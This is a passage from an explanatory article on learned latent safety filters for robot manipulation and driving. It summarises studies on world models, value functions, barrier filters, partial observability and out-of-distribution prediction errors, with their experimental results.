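| Bag lying on the table | 1 | 1, by leaving it there | 1 |
| Bag just yanked upwards, nothing spilled yet | 1 | −1, whatever it does | −1 |
| Sweets on the table | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The classifier rates the yanked bag as safe because no sweets have fallen yet. The value function rates it as unsafe because the robot can no longer prevent a spill, just as the robot boat just before the rocks can no longer avoid hitting them.

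Software learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to spill more sweets. It also learns a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted value. At run time, the filter predicts the latent vector z′ that would follow the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The threshold allows for learning errors and was 0.3 on the real robot.

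### The first experiments

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because they could compute the correct answer for this task. The image-based filter correctly classified 97.6% of states as safe or doomed, compared with 98.0% for a filter that learned from the true state. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter prevented a collision 240 times and the true-state filter 246 times.

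In the next task, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and left no run unfinished. With 50 runs per method, this difference is about 1.8 standard errors. A competing filter based on expected cost reached 22% at its strictest setting, but 70% of its runs ended without the block being lifted.

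For the bag of sweets, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a real robot arm, 150 of which showed spills. They then filtered a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. The same filter also worked on bags of other colours. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, which came in stiffer bags, probably because the world model had only learned how one type of bag moves.

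The switching rule is abrupt, so when the safety policy takes over while the robot is lifting the bag badly, it prevents the spill but often leaves the bag on the table. A barrier function would correct the action only as much as necessary. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain why the learned value function V does not work as one. The classifier's output jumps from clearly positive to clearly negative, so V is nearly flat until just before a failure and gives almost all candidate actions the same score. They added a training penalty that makes the classifier's output change gradually between safe and failed examples, without changing the labels. They also trained V on actions from the task policy, since those are the actions it has to score.

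The resulting filter tries thousands of actions and, among those that keep V above a fixed fraction of its current value, picks the one closest to the proposed action. In 60 runs with the bag, neither this latent barrier filter nor the switching filter allowed a spill, but the robot completed the lift in 80% of runs with the barrier filter and 38% with the switching filter. When the barrier filter was trained without the penalty, the completion rate was also 38%.

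In both designs, the classifier fixes in advance what counts as a failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply, at run time, an image of the outcome to avoid. Its filter treats every latent vector that is similar enough to that image as a failure. It calibrates the similarity threshold on labelled pairs of images, but this does not cover errors in the value function.

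### Hazards the camera does not show

A latent safety filter does not need a state estimate, but it still relies on accurate information about the state. Its response is computed from the latent vector, which must retain whatever determines safety. If a safe scene and a dangerous one produce the same vector, the filter's response to both is the same, as in the shared-input argument.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested safety filters learned from camera images on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter trained on colour and infrared images lifted it in all 20 trials, while one trained only on colour images failed to do so in 85% of trials.

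The colour images contained little information about whether the wax was too hot, but the usual accuracy score would not have shown this. A simple classifier using these images was right 87% of the time, mainly because the wax was seldom too hot. When safe and overheated wax counted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that a colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while an infrared image removed 80%.

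The remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but must predict both colour and infrared images. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its timing was poor because colour images do not show temperature. On a brightness scale where 0.75 marks overheating, the filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.70 on average. The filter that used infrared only in training intervened at 0.52 on average, with almost three times the spread.

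This remedy works because lifting the pan is safe whether the wax is hot or cool. The robot can learn that lifting prevents overheating even if it cannot learn when lifting is necessary. Without that information, it acts conservatively and often lifts the pan too early.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but does not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The world model trained on colour images put the risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once in 50 trials.

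Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction, the calibration method described for shields, to choose a risk threshold that should let through about 12% of spills. The threshold was 24% with the touch sensor and 2% without it. Both filters let the robot spill rice from 14% of full bottles. With empty bottles, which are harmless to tilt, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pouring movements and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter refused most harmless movements because it lacked the touch data.

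### When safe and unsafe scenes look alike to the filter

An encoder can also discard information that the camera shows. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove that this can make every possible filter on the latent vector fail. In their example, the state is two numbers and the encoder keeps only the first. The second grows by itself without ever affecting the first, and as it grows, the system becomes less safe without limit.

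Suppose the latent vector contains the wax pan's position but not its temperature, and the pan stays on the hotplate. The latent vector does not change, and the world model correctly predicts this, so its prediction error is zero while the wax burns. A monitor that uses only latent vectors and actions can't distinguish a burning pan from a cool one, because its input is the same for both.

If the hidden quantity settles down by itself, a guarantee is possible, but it needs two margins. Let h be the true safety function, which is negative when the system is unsafe. A suitable latent barrier then guarantees

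h ≥ −(σ + D)

Here σ covers errors in the world model. D covers the differences in true safety between states that share a latent vector.

Suppose h is the number of degrees by which the wax is below its limit, prediction errors can lower the barrier's value by at most 0.5 degrees per second, and the barrier condition uses α(h) = 0.5h. Then σ is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 degree. If pans with the same latent vector differ by up to 8 degrees and the barrier is set for the coolest of them, D is 8, so the wax may exceed its limit by up to 9 degrees. To keep the wax below its limit, the designer has to set the filter's limit 9 degrees lower and check that the filter can still satisfy the barrier condition at that temperature.

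An encoder can have a small prediction error and still have a large D. In tests with a simulated pole on a cart, D indicated which encoders had a useful bound, but the prediction error did not.

In practice, D is hard to compute because it requires the true state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, therefore developed a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions labelled as safe or unsafe. They grouped similar latent vectors and actions into cells, because two latent vectors rarely match exactly. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to block every recorded unsafe one.

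They measured the overlap in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The software receives the ball's position and speed directly, but a block in its way appears only in the images. They compared three designs:

- Plain world model: a classifier works from the latent vector of a world model trained without safety labels.
- Joint training: the world model also learns to predict the safety labels.
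- Separate encoder: a second encoder learns only from the safety labels, and the planner keeps the original world model.

They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Result | Plain world model | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, where the block was the hazard | 15% | 12% | 3% |
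| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The figures for hazards caused by the block show a weakness of the calibration. The 2% limit applies to an average over all hazards, most of which involve walls, so a filter can meet it even if its latent vector contains almost no information about the block.

Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the plain world model did not get both scenes right in any pair. With joint training, it got both right in 10% of pairs, and with the separate encoder, in 86%. The block was visible in the images, but a world model can learn to predict its own latent vectors without retaining information about the block.

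Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. With the separate encoder, only 7% did. The other two filters allowed contact in fewer runs, 4% and 1%, but stopped the ball short of the goal in more than 60% of runs. The comparison covers one maze and one world model. The exact overlap depends on the number of cells, although the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every number tested.

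A separate encoder can recover only information that is in the images, so it would have helped with the block but not with the temperature of the wax.

### Wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations

Even if the latent vector retains everything relevant, the world model can predict the wrong future. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car heading into an area missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions rates the dangerous action as safe.

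The UNISafe filter trains several networks to predict the next latent vector. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure. The value function is trained on these failures too, so the safety policy also avoids situations that would lead to unfamiliar ones.

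Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in 1,000 simulated runs. A robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% |

UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original filter. On a real robot, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the original filter.

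Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only familiar recordings. This guarantees a limit on how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not on how many wrong predictions it treats as familiar.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such cases, based on a widely used type of world model tested on four simulated control tasks. When a long series of predictions began in an unfamiliar situation, it tended to drift back to familiar latent vectors. The networks then agreed again, even though the predictions no longer matched what would really happen. The paper describes part of this evidence as qualitative. Disagreement did reliably identify individual unfamiliar steps, so a filter may still catch the moment when a prediction goes wrong, but later agreement does not show that the prediction is right again.

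The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) measures the distance between each predicted latent vector and the one that the encoder computes from the robot's next image. It sets a radius based on recent distances and uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction. Suppose V is 0.4 at the prediction and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.2. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.3 and the action goes ahead, but with a radius of 3, it is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

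In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks kept making similar predictions to one another, and the car hit an obstacle. With the adaptive filter, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the world model received images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In their simulated tests, UNISafe had the fewest failures when they changed the conditions after training, though it often left the task unfinished.

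The adaptive filter can respond only after a prediction has been wrong, which may be too late if the first error is fatal. It also needs an encoder that retains the relevant information. If the latent vector omits the temperature of the wax, the predicted and observed vectors agree even while the wax burns, and the radius stays small. UNISafe depends on its encoder in the same way, since its networks also predict only latent vectors.

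### What can still be proved

With a conventional barrier function and a known error bound, an engineer can prove that a machine stays in its safe set. Nakamura and colleagues write that their original filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. A proof with the margins σ and D would apply to the real system, but computing those margins requires the true state, which the method was meant to do without.

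With the settings of the tomato experiment, Cao and Bansal's theorem applies to a 150-step run with a probability of at least 75%. When it does, it guarantees that the prediction error stays within the radius in at least 44% of steps. It does not bound the probability of failure.

The maze study by Mootz and colleagues comes closer to a safety guarantee. If the filter accepts at most 2% of unsafe actions and braking always works, each proposed action has at most a 2% chance of taking the system out of the recoverable states. But at a 2% error rate, a planner that proposes 50 unsafe actions has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the filter's errors are independent. The calibration used random actions, and a planner's actions may be harder to judge.

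The loss of a proof matters more when a method that has one is available. For the car and the round obstacle, the image-based filter was slightly less accurate than one given the true state, so a designer who can measure the car's position has little reason to give up the proof. No comparable proof exists for the bag of sweets, and the filter prevented most spills. A robot that carries an open bag near people could use both methods, with a conventional barrier to keep its distance from them and a latent filter to avoid spilling the sweets. If the two required different actions, the barrier should take priority, because a collision is worse than a spill and only the barrier has a proof.
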